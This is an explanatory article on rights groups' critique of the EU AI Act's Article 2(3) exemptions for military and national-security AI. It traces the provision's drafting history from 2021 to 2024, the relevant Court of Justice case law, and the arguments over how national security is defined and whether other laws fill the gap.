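# Rights groups' critique of the national-security and military exemptions in the EU AI Act

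## What does Article 2(3) exclude from the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public authorities across the EU. The Act sorts AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive areas such as policing and migration, remain legal but must meet technical and oversight duties. Makers of tools such as chatbots have a lighter transparency duty and must let people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI carries no duties. The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The duties on high-risk systems in the listed areas were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),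 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 2(3) contains two exemptions from the AI Act. The military exemption covers AI that serves exclusively military or defence purposes, and the national-security exemption covers AI that serves exclusively national-security purposes. Where either applies, the people who build and use the system have no duties under the Act.

The main critics of the provision are civil-society groups that campaigned jointly on the law. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, led the coalition. Its members included Amnesty International; Access Now, an international digital-rights group; the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal conditions for civic activity; and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties). ECNL made early, concrete proposals on military and national-security AI, which EDRi's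 *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) presented with the endorsement of Access Now and several other groups. In September 2023 more than 60 organisations, by the count in Liberties' *Civil Society Calls on EU Legislators*, wrote to the EU's lawmakers. In their letter, which Amnesty International (2023) published, they asked for "no blanket national security exemption". After the negotiators settled the text, *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024) set out the objections of ECNL, Liberties and the European Civic Forum. The groups accept that security can justify exceptions but object to a general one.

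### The wording

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* begins by excluding areas outside EU law. It adds that the Act does not "in any event" affect member states' competences (legal powers) over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. This opening adds little to the EU treaties, which already leave national security to each member state, and it does not mention armies or defence.

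The main exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...".

The word "exclusively" restricts vendors much more than agencies. A single further purpose, such as ordinary police work, defeats the exclusion, but the phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to a particular act, such as selling or using a system, rather than permanently to the product. If a company sells face-recognition software to both police forces and intelligence services, it does not sell the software exclusively for national security, so the sale falls under the Act. An intelligence service that buys a copy may still use it exclusively for national security, and that use falls outside the Act.

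The phrase "with or without modification" means that the exclusion can cover off-the-shelf commercial software. An agency does not need to adapt the product or commission a military version of it.

The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor that runs surveillance software for an intelligence service is therefore treated the same as the service itself. Because the exclusion depends on the purpose, an army or intelligence service is not automatically exempt.

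A separate sentence in Article 2(3) deals with systems that have not been marketed or put into service in the EU. The Act ordinarily covers providers and users of such systems in other countries if someone uses the output in the EU, because otherwise a European firm could escape the rules by sending its data abroad for processing. Article 2(3) exempts these systems when their output is used in the EU only for an excluded purpose. For example, if an American company matches faces on servers in Virginia and sends the resulting names to a European intelligence service that uses them exclusively for national security, neither the company nor the service has any obligations under the Act.

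Article 2(3) does not define national security or set a procedure for invoking the exemption. Under Article 6 of the adopted text, as the Council of the EU published it, a provider who thinks that a system in a listed sensitive area is not high-risk must document that assessment before selling the system, register the system, and give the authorities the documentation if they ask. Article 2(3) requires none of these steps from an agency that thinks its purpose is national security.

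### The reasons in Recital 24, and its rules for mixed use

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the provisions and help courts interpret them but impose no duties. In Recital 24 of the AI Act, lawmakers justified the two exemptions separately.

EU legislators justified the exclusion for military and defence purposes by citing the treaty provision that reserves national security to the member states and the special character of national and EU defence policy. They added that public international law already governs these activities and is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force. The laws of war bind every member state, even if one can doubt how well they cope with AI.

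The recital justifies the national-security exemption by the same treaty provision, the "specific nature and operational needs" of national-security work, and the national rules that apply to it. It does not identify those rules or set a minimum for what they should contain. The exemption therefore leaves people with whatever law their own country has enacted, rather than the common body of law that applies under the military exemption. This makes its justification weaker than the military one and helps explain why the groups' campaign concentrated on national security.

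Under the rest of the recital, if somebody takes a system built for an excluded purpose and uses it for another, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. For instance, an army's image-analysis software might help to find flood victims, or a police force might borrow an intelligence service's search tool. Whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies with the Act, unless it already does.

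A dual-use system, marketed both for an excluded purpose and for another purpose such as policing, falls within the Act from the start, and its provider must meet the Act's requirements. Security bodies may still use such a system for their own purposes outside the Act. They may do the same with a product marketed only for civilian or police use, but the exemption covers only their use of it. A system moved from an excluded purpose to a non-excluded one becomes subject to the Act.

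### How the Commission reads the exemption

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contain the fullest official interpretation of Article 2(3). The European Commission published them two days after the Act's bans began to apply. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

On most points the Commission follows Recital 24 closely. It confirms that a system's purpose determines whether the Act excludes it, regardless of who operates it. It gives the example of a company that offers remote biometric identification (software that identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces) for law enforcement and national security, among other purposes. That system is dual-use, so the company must comply with the Act. The Commission also slightly tightens the rule on changed use, saying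 that anyone who puts an excluded system to a use the Act covers must verify its compliance before the new use begins.

The Commission's guidelines define the limits of national security more firmly than the recital does. The Commission uses the Court of Justice's definition, which centres on threats that could seriously destabilise a country, and notes that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside that definition. It says the Act applies whenever police use AI to protect public security, which means protection against crime and disorder. It says the Act also covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

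This helps only to a point, because terrorism can fall under both national security and law enforcement. The Court's definition of national security expressly includes terrorist activities, while Article 5 of the Act lists the threat of a terrorist attack among the grounds on which police may use live face recognition. The same plot can therefore be a matter of national security when an intelligence service watches the suspects and a matter of law enforcement when the police do. The guidelines rely on the purpose of the use to distinguish the two, but in such a case the agency itself is usually the best source of evidence about its purpose.

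### One product, three sets of customers

Software that uses existing street cameras to compare the faces of people crossing a city square with a watchlist in real time is a form of remote biometric identification. The Act lists this use as high-risk, so under the ordinary rules both the vendor and the customer would have duties.

Suppose first that the vendor supplies the software only to an intelligence service, which uses it only to gather intelligence. The Commission's guidelines contain almost exactly this example and treat the use as excluded. The service does not have to register the system or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (a check of the system's effects on people's rights, which certain users of high-risk systems must make before first use). The Act's technical requirements do not bind the vendor, and none of its bans apply.

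The exemption makes more difference to some bans than to others. The ban on live face recognition in public places covers only use for law enforcement, so a pure intelligence operation might well escape it even without Article 2(3). Other bans in Article 5 have no such limit. Article 5 forbids anyone to build a face database by untargeted scraping. It also forbids systems that infer a person's political opinions or religion from biometric data, with an exception for some sorting of such data in law enforcement. If the intelligence service wanted the software to guess the religion of people in the square, this ban would apply if Article 2(3) did not exist.

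Other laws would still apply. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and argues that EU data-protection law continues to apply where private companies originally collected the data. These rules give people in the square some protection, but they don't require anyone to test the software.

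Now suppose that only the police buy it. Article 5 bans the live use unless it is strictly necessary for certain aims. The police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and they may trace suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even for these aims, several conditions apply:

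- The member state must have passed a law that permits the use, and the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.
- The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency registration can follow later.
- A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete what they have gathered.
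- The police must notify each use to the data-protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

If the police run the software on old recordings instead, the ban no longer applies, but the high-risk duties still do. They cannot avoid the ban by delaying the live feed for a few minutes, since the lawmakers ruled that out in the recitals.

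The vendor must manage the product's risks throughout its life, test it, use training data of adequate quality and keep technical documentation. These duties now start on 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market by then and intended for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. Article 5's conditions on live police use are not delayed.

Finally, suppose that the vendor sells the same software to both the police and the intelligence service. The system is then dual-use, and the vendor has the same technical duties as if the police were its only customer. Only the police need the assessment, registration and court order, but the intelligence service also receives a product that the vendor has had to test and document. If the service lends its access to the police for a weekend to look for a robbery suspect, the police rules apply for that weekend.

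Vogiatzoglou concludes in a Verfassungsblog article that vendors who serve both markets will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, because an intelligence service can buy the compliant version and a vendor may find one product cheaper than two. But a vendor with a large enough security customer could build a separate product for it, and that product would be exempt from the Act's technical duties.

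### Exceptions for police and borders

The Act also sets looser rules for police and border authorities than for other users. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch (2024), the same groups object that police and migration authorities, unlike other users, need not publish a summary of their impact assessments, and that their systems appear only in a database closed to the public. Under the recitals, border-control areas do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live face recognition does not apply there. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told Computer Weekly that "the most dangerous systems are not meaningfully banned" when police and migration authorities use them.

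These complaints, which may be right, concern exceptions within a law that still applies. Regulators can see a police force's entry in the closed database, even though the public cannot. Face recognition at the border is still classed as high-risk, and its vendor must test it. National authorities must report every year on how police use live face recognition in public places, and the Commission must publish the aggregated figures, which will not cover intelligence services, even if they use the same cameras in the same places.

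## How did the exemption widen between 2021 and 2024?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that exempted only military AI. Seven months later, a draft from the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate laws, also exempted national security. The Council broadened the exemption's wording further in 2022. It seemed to back down in December 2023, at the end of its negotiations with the European Parliament, but the final text still excluded national security from the Act.

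The table compares the main versions.

| Version | Excluded purposes | Exclusive purpose required? | Private contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Slovenian draft in the Council, November 2021 | Military, national security | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Council's negotiating position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | No | Covered |
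| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Military | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Text the Council tabled, December 2023 | Military, defence | Yes | Covered |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Yes | Covered |

### From military AI to national security

The Commission's proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital limited this exclusion to uses entirely under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which governments largely run among themselves. The exclusion did not mention national security.

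The Council presidency, which passes to a different government every six months, redrafts the text during negotiations. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021. After 18 governments sent it written comments on the first part of the Act, Slovenia added national security to the exclusion. In a progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), it called this the main change to the Act's scope. (The Council's notes on the Act all have this title, so they can be told apart only by date.) The Council of the EU's draft of 29 November 2021 contained the new wording, which excluded systems developed or used "exclusively for military or national security purposes".

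Slovenia presented the addition as a clarification, since the EU treaties already leave national security to each member state. But it gave much less thought to national security than to the military. It expanded one of the Commission's recitals to justify the military exclusion and to say that a military system would come under the Act if somebody used it for another purpose, but it wrote no such rule for national security. If a company had developed a search tool exclusively for an intelligence service, and the service had later lent it to the police, the company could have argued that the tool's origin kept it permanently outside the Act, because the draft exempted systems "developed or used" for an excluded purpose.

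The same draft also widened the military exemption. Slovenia removed the Commission's reference to the common foreign and security policy and relied instead on the special character of national and EU defence policy.

These drafts were for internal use, but Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, soon posted both in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. In March 2022, ECNL (2022) compared Slovenia's wording with the Commission's in a briefing on the Act's scope. The rights groups therefore knew of the national-security exemption almost from the start.

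### The Council's negotiating position

By late 2022 the Council had a much broader version of the exemption, which the Czech presidency probably wrote. According to a Council note of 25 November 2022, the preceding French presidency had mainly redrafted the later articles, and the Czech presidency then drafted several compromise versions of the whole Act.

The new wording appears in the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023, which sets the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of each article side by side. This wording excluded AI systems "if and insofar" as people sold or used them for activities outside EU law, "and in any event activities concerning military, defence or national security". The exclusion applied whatever type of entity carried out the activities, so private contractors could benefit as well as intelligence services.

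The new text dropped the word "exclusively". "Activities concerning" national security is also a looser test than national-security purposes, because a police operation can concern national security without having that as its aim. The new text was tighter than Slovenia's in one respect, because it no longer excluded systems based on the purpose they were developed for. This dealt with the problem of the borrowed search tool.

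According to Verfassungsblog, governments first sought a broad exemption of this kind in 2021, in the proposed ePrivacy Regulation on the confidentiality of electronic communications. The AI Act repeats that provision almost word for word. The governments were responding to Court of Justice rulings that EU law can apply when a state makes private companies do national-security work.

Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions, approved the text unanimously and without changes on 18 November 2022. Ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's general approach, its agreed position for negotiations with Parliament. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the exemptions for the military, defence and national security reflected the wishes of "a number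 of Member States".

More than two years later, journalists at Investigate Europe obtained over 100 internal documents from the ambassadors' meetings. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports that, according to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, which the article does not date, eight governments supported the French position: Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria.

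France used strong language, but it was defending an exclusion that was already in that day's draft and had been in the Council's texts for a year. Maggiore and colleagues instead present France as the driving force behind the exemption. All 27 ambassadors had approved the text, so the list of eight doesn't mean that the other 18 governments disagreed. But if France and the eight held together, no presidency could trade the exemption away without their consent. They have a little over 40 per cent of the EU's population, and under the Council's voting rules four or more governments with over 35 per cent can block a law.

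### The negotiations of 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It left Article 2(3) as the Commission had written it, so it entered the negotiations with an exemption for military AI only. In the Council's side-by-side comparison, Parliament's column for Article 2(3) is empty.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission began their closed talks, known as a trilogue, that same day. They met again on 18 July, and that month 150 civil-society organisations called on them to put people and fundamental rights first. In September, more than 60 organisations sent the letter asking for no blanket exemption for national security.

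Spain, which now held the presidency, told the other governments in a note of 25 September that it wanted to explore moving towards Parliament's position. But it asked them to accept only a "minor alignment" with the Data Act, an EU law on access to data whose wording the institutions had already agreed.

Spain's changes were minor. The draft attached to the Council of the EU note still excluded activities concerning national security and still did not require an exclusive purpose. Spain dropped the phrase "in any event" and replaced "the type of entity carrying out those activities" with the type of entity "entrusted by the Member States" to carry out the relevant tasks. The second change could have mattered for contractors, because a company would presumably have had to show that a government had given it the job, but it would not have met the groups' demand.

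Even this seems to have been too much for some governments. According to the presidency's next note, published by the Council of the EU on 17 October 2023, the ambassadors gave Spain more room on 29 September to negotiate on how to classify high-risk systems and which uses to list. The note does not mention similar room on the scope of the Act. The negotiators met in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October but failed to agree on any of the three topics.

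Spain had been treating national security as part of the general question of what the Act covers. In October it moved the exemption into a package with the bans and the exceptions for police, where each side could trade concessions. It also suggested two softer versions of the exemption and asked the ambassadors for their views.

Under the first option, the Act would have been "without prejudice to" the member states' powers over defence and national security, "in line with EU law". This would have removed the categorical exclusion, even for defence. Anyone who claimed to be outside the Act would have had to rely on the treaties, and the courts would have decided how far those powers reach. Under the second, the Act would have kept the Council's exclusion for defence but used more flexible wording for national security, perhaps taken from the Data Act. Spain added that the recitals could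 mention the relevant case law.

In an undated status report from the autumn, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, campaigners from several rights groups wrote that Parliament and the Commission had proposed a compromise. It would only have restated how the treaties divide powers between the EU and its members, which sounds very much like Spain's first option. The campaigners also cited media reports that most governments, "notably France and Germany", were blocking any compromise. Investigate Europe's documents support this for France. The evidence about Germany's role is thinner, because it is not among the eight governments that Maggiore and colleagues name.

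It is hard to tell whether the letters had any effect. The September letter and Spain's search for softer wording came within weeks of each other, but Spain said its proposals were needed to reach agreement with Parliament, which had refused since June to widen the exemption. The groups and Parliament wanted much the same thing, and the letters may have helped Parliament's negotiators hold their position.

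On 29 November, a week before the last round of negotiations, campaigners wrote to the Council in *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), urging it to regulate the use of AI by police, migration and national-security authorities. The ambassadors met the same day, and according to Maggiore and colleagues, several of them resisted stricter rules. Denmark wanted any ban on emotion recognition to be proportionate. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position and were generally critical of extending bans to law enforcement.

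### The December deal

The last round began on 6 December. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators first dealt with general-purpose AI, then spent Friday 8 December, from nine in the morning until shortly before midnight, on the bans and national security.

During the talks, the Council tabled a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which the journalist Maximilian Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. It begins with Article 2, under which the Act would not apply to areas outside EU law and would be "without prejudice to" the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrusted with the work. A separate sentence excluded AI systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes".

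This was close to Spain's second option from October, and a real concession compared with the Council's 2022 position. The text protected governments' powers over national security but did not exclude the national-security systems themselves. If a company sold face-recognition software only to an intelligence service, a regulator could have argued under the tabled text that the company still had to test and document its product, because regulating a private seller does not interfere with the state's own powers. The company could have disputed this, and a court might have sided with the company. If the Act excludes the software outright, the regulator has no legal basis for requiring the tests and documentation.

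The groups saw little sign of a concession at the time. During the talks, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act drama* accused governments of pressing exhausted members of Parliament to put national security and industry interests before people's rights. Most of its examples concerned the bans, such as the one on AI that sorts people by sexual preference. *Landmark AI Deal*, by the think tank CEPA, said governments led by France insisted on a broad exemption for any system used for the military or defence.

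The negotiators announced their agreement on 9 December. The summary in eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* lists military and defence systems as excluded and mentions national security only as a power that member states keep. Agence Europe called the outcome on security a victory for the Council, but it too mentioned only military and defence uses as excluded. The announced deal therefore matched the text that the Council had tabled.

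Unlike the tabled text, the final Act lists national security alongside military and defence purposes, both in the main exclusion and in the sentence on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. It also restores the phrase "in any event", which Spain had offered to drop in September. One change narrowed the exemption, because the final Act requires an exclusive purpose for foreign systems and the tabled text did not.

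National security most likely returned to the text while officials were turning the political deal into legal language. Henning had reported that experts from the three institutions would decide some points only at that stage. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January 2024, presented the final text to governments late that month, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*. The ambassadors approved the agreement on 2 February, and the Council added the final compromise text to its original announcement, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the same day. A source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

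If this is right, the change happened between 9 December and late January. The negotiators may instead have agreed on it by the night of 8 December, and the announcement may have been loosely worded. Some of them may have thought that excluding national-security systems only spelled out what the sentence on state powers already implied. The Council's notes and the press reports do not show which of these happened, who asked for the change or what reason they gave. France and several other governments were still seeking changes in January, but Agence Europe's example of what France and Germany wanted to relax is the rules on the most powerful AI systems.

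### Was it a last-minute exemption?

The Council first proposed the national-security exemption in November 2021 and made it part of its official position a year later. Its press release of 6 December 2022, which a Commission website republished in Futurium's *Council of EU*, mentioned the exemption explicitly. Comparing only the announcement of 9 December 2023 with the final Act could therefore give the false impression that governments slipped in the exemption at the last stage. As far as the evidence goes, they did add the final wording then. It is fair to complain about that process, because the exclusion announced to the public in December 2023 was narrower than the one the EU adopted.

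Someone on Parliament's side of the negotiations anonymously told Maggiore and colleagues, referring to the exemption, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." Parliament did lose on the main question, since it had wanted no exclusion for national security at all.

But the Council did not get everything it had asked for in 2022. Its position had dropped the Commission's requirement that exempt systems serve only exempt purposes, and the final Act restored it. Under the Council's wording, a company that sold the same product to police forces and intelligence services could have argued that the Act did not apply "insofar" as it sold to the intelligence services, and that it owed them no testing or documentation. The final wording rules out that argument because a product sold to both is a dual-use system, which the Act covers.

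## What do the groups object to, and do their arguments hold?

In April 2024, three weeks after Parliament approved the AI Act, the groups argued that the national-security exemption was unlawful as well as unwise. The coalition's joint analysis, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), called it "not justified under EU treaties" and contrary to the case law of the Court of Justice. Day and colleagues used almost the same words. The groups also object that governments can stretch the term "national security" and that the Act exempts private suppliers along with the state. Both objections would still matter if the exemption turned out to be lawful.

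### Does the exemption break EU law?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states and says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have long taken this to mean that EU law does not apply to matters of national security.

The Court of Justice rejected that reading in two judgments of October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order phone and internet companies to send the intelligence agencies bulk records of their customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such records on all their customers. The governments argued that these laws served national security and so fell outside EU law. The Court replied in *La Quadrature du Net* that a national-security purpose alone "cannot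 render EU law inapplicable", a passage quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022).

The Court looked at who had to handle the data. If a state makes a private company keep or hand over records, EU privacy law applies to that duty. If an intelligence service intercepts messages itself, without requiring the company to do anything, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) concluded that the treaty's exemption now covers only the activities of intelligence agencies, narrowly understood.

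Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog that it therefore "arguably" conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the AI Act.

A good reply is that in the 2020 cases, states were trying to escape an EU law that already bound the companies, whereas in the AI Act, EU lawmakers were deciding how far their law should reach. Parliament and the Council could lawfully have passed no AI Act. Article 4(2) limits what the EU may regulate, but it does not oblige the EU to regulate everything within that limit.

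The 2020 judgments give this reply some support. In them, the Court explained why it was departing from its 2006 ruling that the data-protection law of the time did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to the American authorities for security purposes. It said that the older law excluded security-related processing in general, whoever carried it out, while the law on electronic communications required a distinction between states and companies. Article 2(3) looks much more like the older law, whose exclusion the Court applied to private companies in 2006. But that was before the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in 2009, and the Court did not test the exclusion against it.

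So the groups' claim that the exemption contradicts settled case law is too strong. Two ECNL staff members, Prabu and Wisniak (2026), have since been more careful. In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, they list as an open question whether rulings "rooted in electronic communications" extend to AI systems.

A more modest version of the argument holds. The 2020 rulings show that the EU may regulate companies that do national-security work, so the treaty did not require lawmakers to exempt them. ECNL argued similarly in 2022 that the AI Act sets basic rules for a market in products and leaves security policy to the states. It also cited the EU's shared powers over "freedom, security and justice" and two programmes in which national leaders promised to consider the security of the whole Union. The programmes add little because they were political plans that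 expired in 2009 and 2014.

ECNL's market argument is stronger for vendors than for intelligence services. Requiring a company to test its software barely affects a state's control over its own security, whereas forbidding an intelligence service to use a kind of surveillance limits that control directly. Under the 2020 rulings, a service that builds and runs its own system is also probably acting outside the scope of EU law. Even if the groups won in court, they might therefore secure duties only for vendors. The services could still escape the Act's bans and the fundamental rights impact assessment, the safeguards the groups most want against mass face recognition.

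The Court could also narrow the exemption, which seems more likely than striking it down. Vogiatzoglou notes that the Court interprets security exceptions strictly, and cites its ruling against Poland, which had invoked security when it refused to take in asylum seekers under an EU relocation scheme. If a national court referred a case on Article 2(3), the judges could read "exclusively" strictly and ask for evidence of the system's purpose.

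### What counts as national security?

In Amnesty International's September 2023 open letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, the groups complained that national security has no "commonly accepted definition" and that this invites abuse.

EU law has defined national security since *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court said it means protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially direct threats to the population or the state, such as terrorism. ECNL itself quoted this definition in 2022. The AI Act does not repeat it, but a court would surely start from it.

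The Court also tried to separate national security from public security. It said that a threat to national security differs in nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime. A plot to blow up the national parliament therefore threatens national security, while a city's murder rate, however high, is a public-security problem.

Many cases are less clear. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou points out that other EU laws define public security in terms very similar to national security, including threats to public institutions and "the survival of the population". In this reading, the difference depends on how severe and immediate a threat is, which a vendor cannot know when it builds a product.

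In *SpaceNet*, a 2022 case about a German data-retention law, the Court added that a threat to national security must be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state can order companies to keep everyone's records. Prabu and Wisniak want courts to apply the same condition to governments that rely on Article 2(3). This would constrain those governments, but the Act does not contain the condition. A service that scans travel records for plots nobody yet suspects has a national-security purpose, even if it cannot point to a specific threat.

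The lack of checks is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of a definition, because the Court's definition is of little use to the people affected if nobody outside the agency ever applies it. The coalition also points out in its joint analysis that countries have no clear procedures for verifying that a threat is real and serious enough to justify the system. Day and colleagues add that it is unclear how the people affected could challenge a claim that such a threat exists.

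The groups' main example of abuse is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments for breaking into phones. In the article EDRi published in 2022, ECNL described it as a tool developed exclusively for national security, which governments then used for ordinary policing and for spying on ministers, journalists and dissidents. The open letter says this also happened inside the EU, where the targets included journalists, civil society and opposition politicians.

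Pegasus is good evidence that governments misuse security tools and that the purposes they state for them deserve little trust. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the groups do not show that Pegasus is an AI system, and the Act neither bans phone hacking nor lists it as high-risk. So the Act would probably not have stopped these abuses even without the exemption.

ECNL argued from the example of Pegasus that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. It said developers will not build one system for investigating drug gangs and another for bomb threats. This was a strong objection to Slovenia's draft, which exempted systems "developed" exclusively for national security. Under the final text, this overlap in uses partly helps the groups, because the Act covers dual-use systems.

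Vogiatzoglou uses the same overlap to argue that the exemption may matter less than the groups fear. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own AI, so they depend on industry, and vendors may not find it profitable to build a product for them alone. This argument is more plausible for small countries than for France or Germany.

The overlap between policing and national security does not restrain agencies' own use of AI. If an investigation could count as either, the agency has an obvious reason to call it national security, which carries no duties under the Act.

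### Private suppliers and the groups' alternative

An anonymous lawyer for the conservative EPP group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that Article 2(3) "goes against every Constitution". The lawyer said that France, for example, could ask China to take satellite pictures and sell it the data. This is a poor example, because the AI Act does not regulate the sale of photographs, with or without the exemption. The exemption would matter only if someone had used AI to analyse them.

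ECNL made a better argument in 2022, when it said that the Act's technical rules mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and does what its maker claims. Exempting vendors from those rules could leave security agencies with unreliable software, such as face recognition that identifies the wrong person, in the settings where mistakes do most harm.

The governments' answer, in Recital 24, refers to the "operational needs" of national-security work. The recital does not specify these needs, but secrecy is presumably one of them. A vendor's technical file could reveal what a security service can detect, and any regulator who reads it could leak it. That is a reason to restrict access to the file, but not to exempt the vendor from testing the product. The Act already handles a similar problem for the police by keeping their entries in a closed database.

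The groups wanted governments to justify each exception individually under the Charter. The Charter allows limits on most rights if they have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Under that test, a security service searching for a bomber might be able to justify not registering its face-recognition system, but it would struggle to justify leaving the system's accuracy unchecked.

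In March 2022, ECNL proposed an amendment to Article 2(3), which EDRi summarised as removing national security from the exemptions and clarifying the term "military purposes". The amendment did remove national security from the list of excluded purposes, but it also added a sentence saying that "any exemptions" for systems that states use exclusively for national security would not affect the application of EU law to activities already subject to it.

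That sentence does not specify who may grant an exemption or on what grounds. ECNL's explanation calls for an assessment of "strict necessity and proportionality", but the proposed article does not mention one. A government could have cited the new sentence as proof that national-security exemptions exist. The amendment would have achieved its main aim of removing the automatic exclusion, but the courts would have had to settle these questions.

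The case-by-case approach is also difficult for vendors, who must know whether the Act applies before they design and test a product, perhaps years before any particular threat arises. It makes more sense for the agencies that use the system. Prabu and Wisniak suggest borrowing the Court's conditions from the data-retention cases: a judge's prior approval, a time limit, and evidence of a genuine threat. A workable law could apply those conditions to agencies and the ordinary technical duties to every vendor.

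### Do other laws fill the gap?

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little effect in practice. Ekker is very critical of how states use algorithms, but he says that a use of AI is not automatically allowed because the AI Act exempts it, since national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights.

Ekker is right about the law. Article 2(3) does not authorise any surveillance, and a service that needed legal authority before the Act still needs it. Some of the campaign's language obscures this. The joint analysis calls national security "a largely digital rights-free zone", and Day and colleagues use a similar phrase, although constitutional rights and the European Convention still apply.

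Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical aspects of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied in the same article that national oversight mostly begins after a violation. She said people in vulnerable groups often cannot complain or do not expect anyone to take them seriously. Secret surveillance makes this worse, because people who do not know a system has flagged them have no reason to go to court. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems apply before first use, whether or not a victim comes forward, and constitutions seldom require anything comparable for software.

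Vogiatzoglou places more weight on data-protection law. The EU's two main data-protection laws exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog that the 2020 rulings limit this exclusion. If an intelligence service's AI relies on personal data that an internet provider or the police first collected, EU data-protection law applies, and therefore so does the Charter. On this view, the exemption leaves few surveillance systems entirely outside EU law, because most need such data.

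The argument is strongest when a company keeps the data or hands it over, which is what the Court ruled on. It is less certain when the service then analyses the data on its own computers. Data-protection law also serves a different purpose from the AI Act. It can make a transfer of phone records unlawful, but it does not set detailed technical standards for the software that sorts them. Day and colleagues accept that existing EU laws still forbid some harmful AI, but say that enforcing those laws' general principles usually takes litigation, which has often failed to prevent violations.

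### The military exemption

The coalition said much less about military AI. The open letter asks lawmakers only to reject the national-security exclusion, and neither the joint analysis nor Day and colleagues argue against the military exemption. ECNL's 2022 amendment accepted a military exemption in principle. The groups do not explain why they focused less on it, but Parliament never opposed that exemption, so they would have had no ally in the negotiations.

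The fullest objection came in August 2023 from ECNL and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for international rules on autonomous weapons. In *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, Fanucci and Connolly called for an end to blanket exemptions for military and defence AI as well as for national security. They also wanted risk and impact assessments before such systems are deployed and throughout their use. A month later, EDRi republished a short summary, *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech*.

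Fanucci and Connolly point out that much military AI is unrelated to weapons. Armed forces can use it to sort job applications, train staff, map territory or recognise faces at a border. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, has used Clearview AI's face-recognition software to identify Russians. Such tools can still violate privacy or discriminate. Fanucci and Connolly cite an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men. An army that sorted applicants with similar software could discriminate in the same way.

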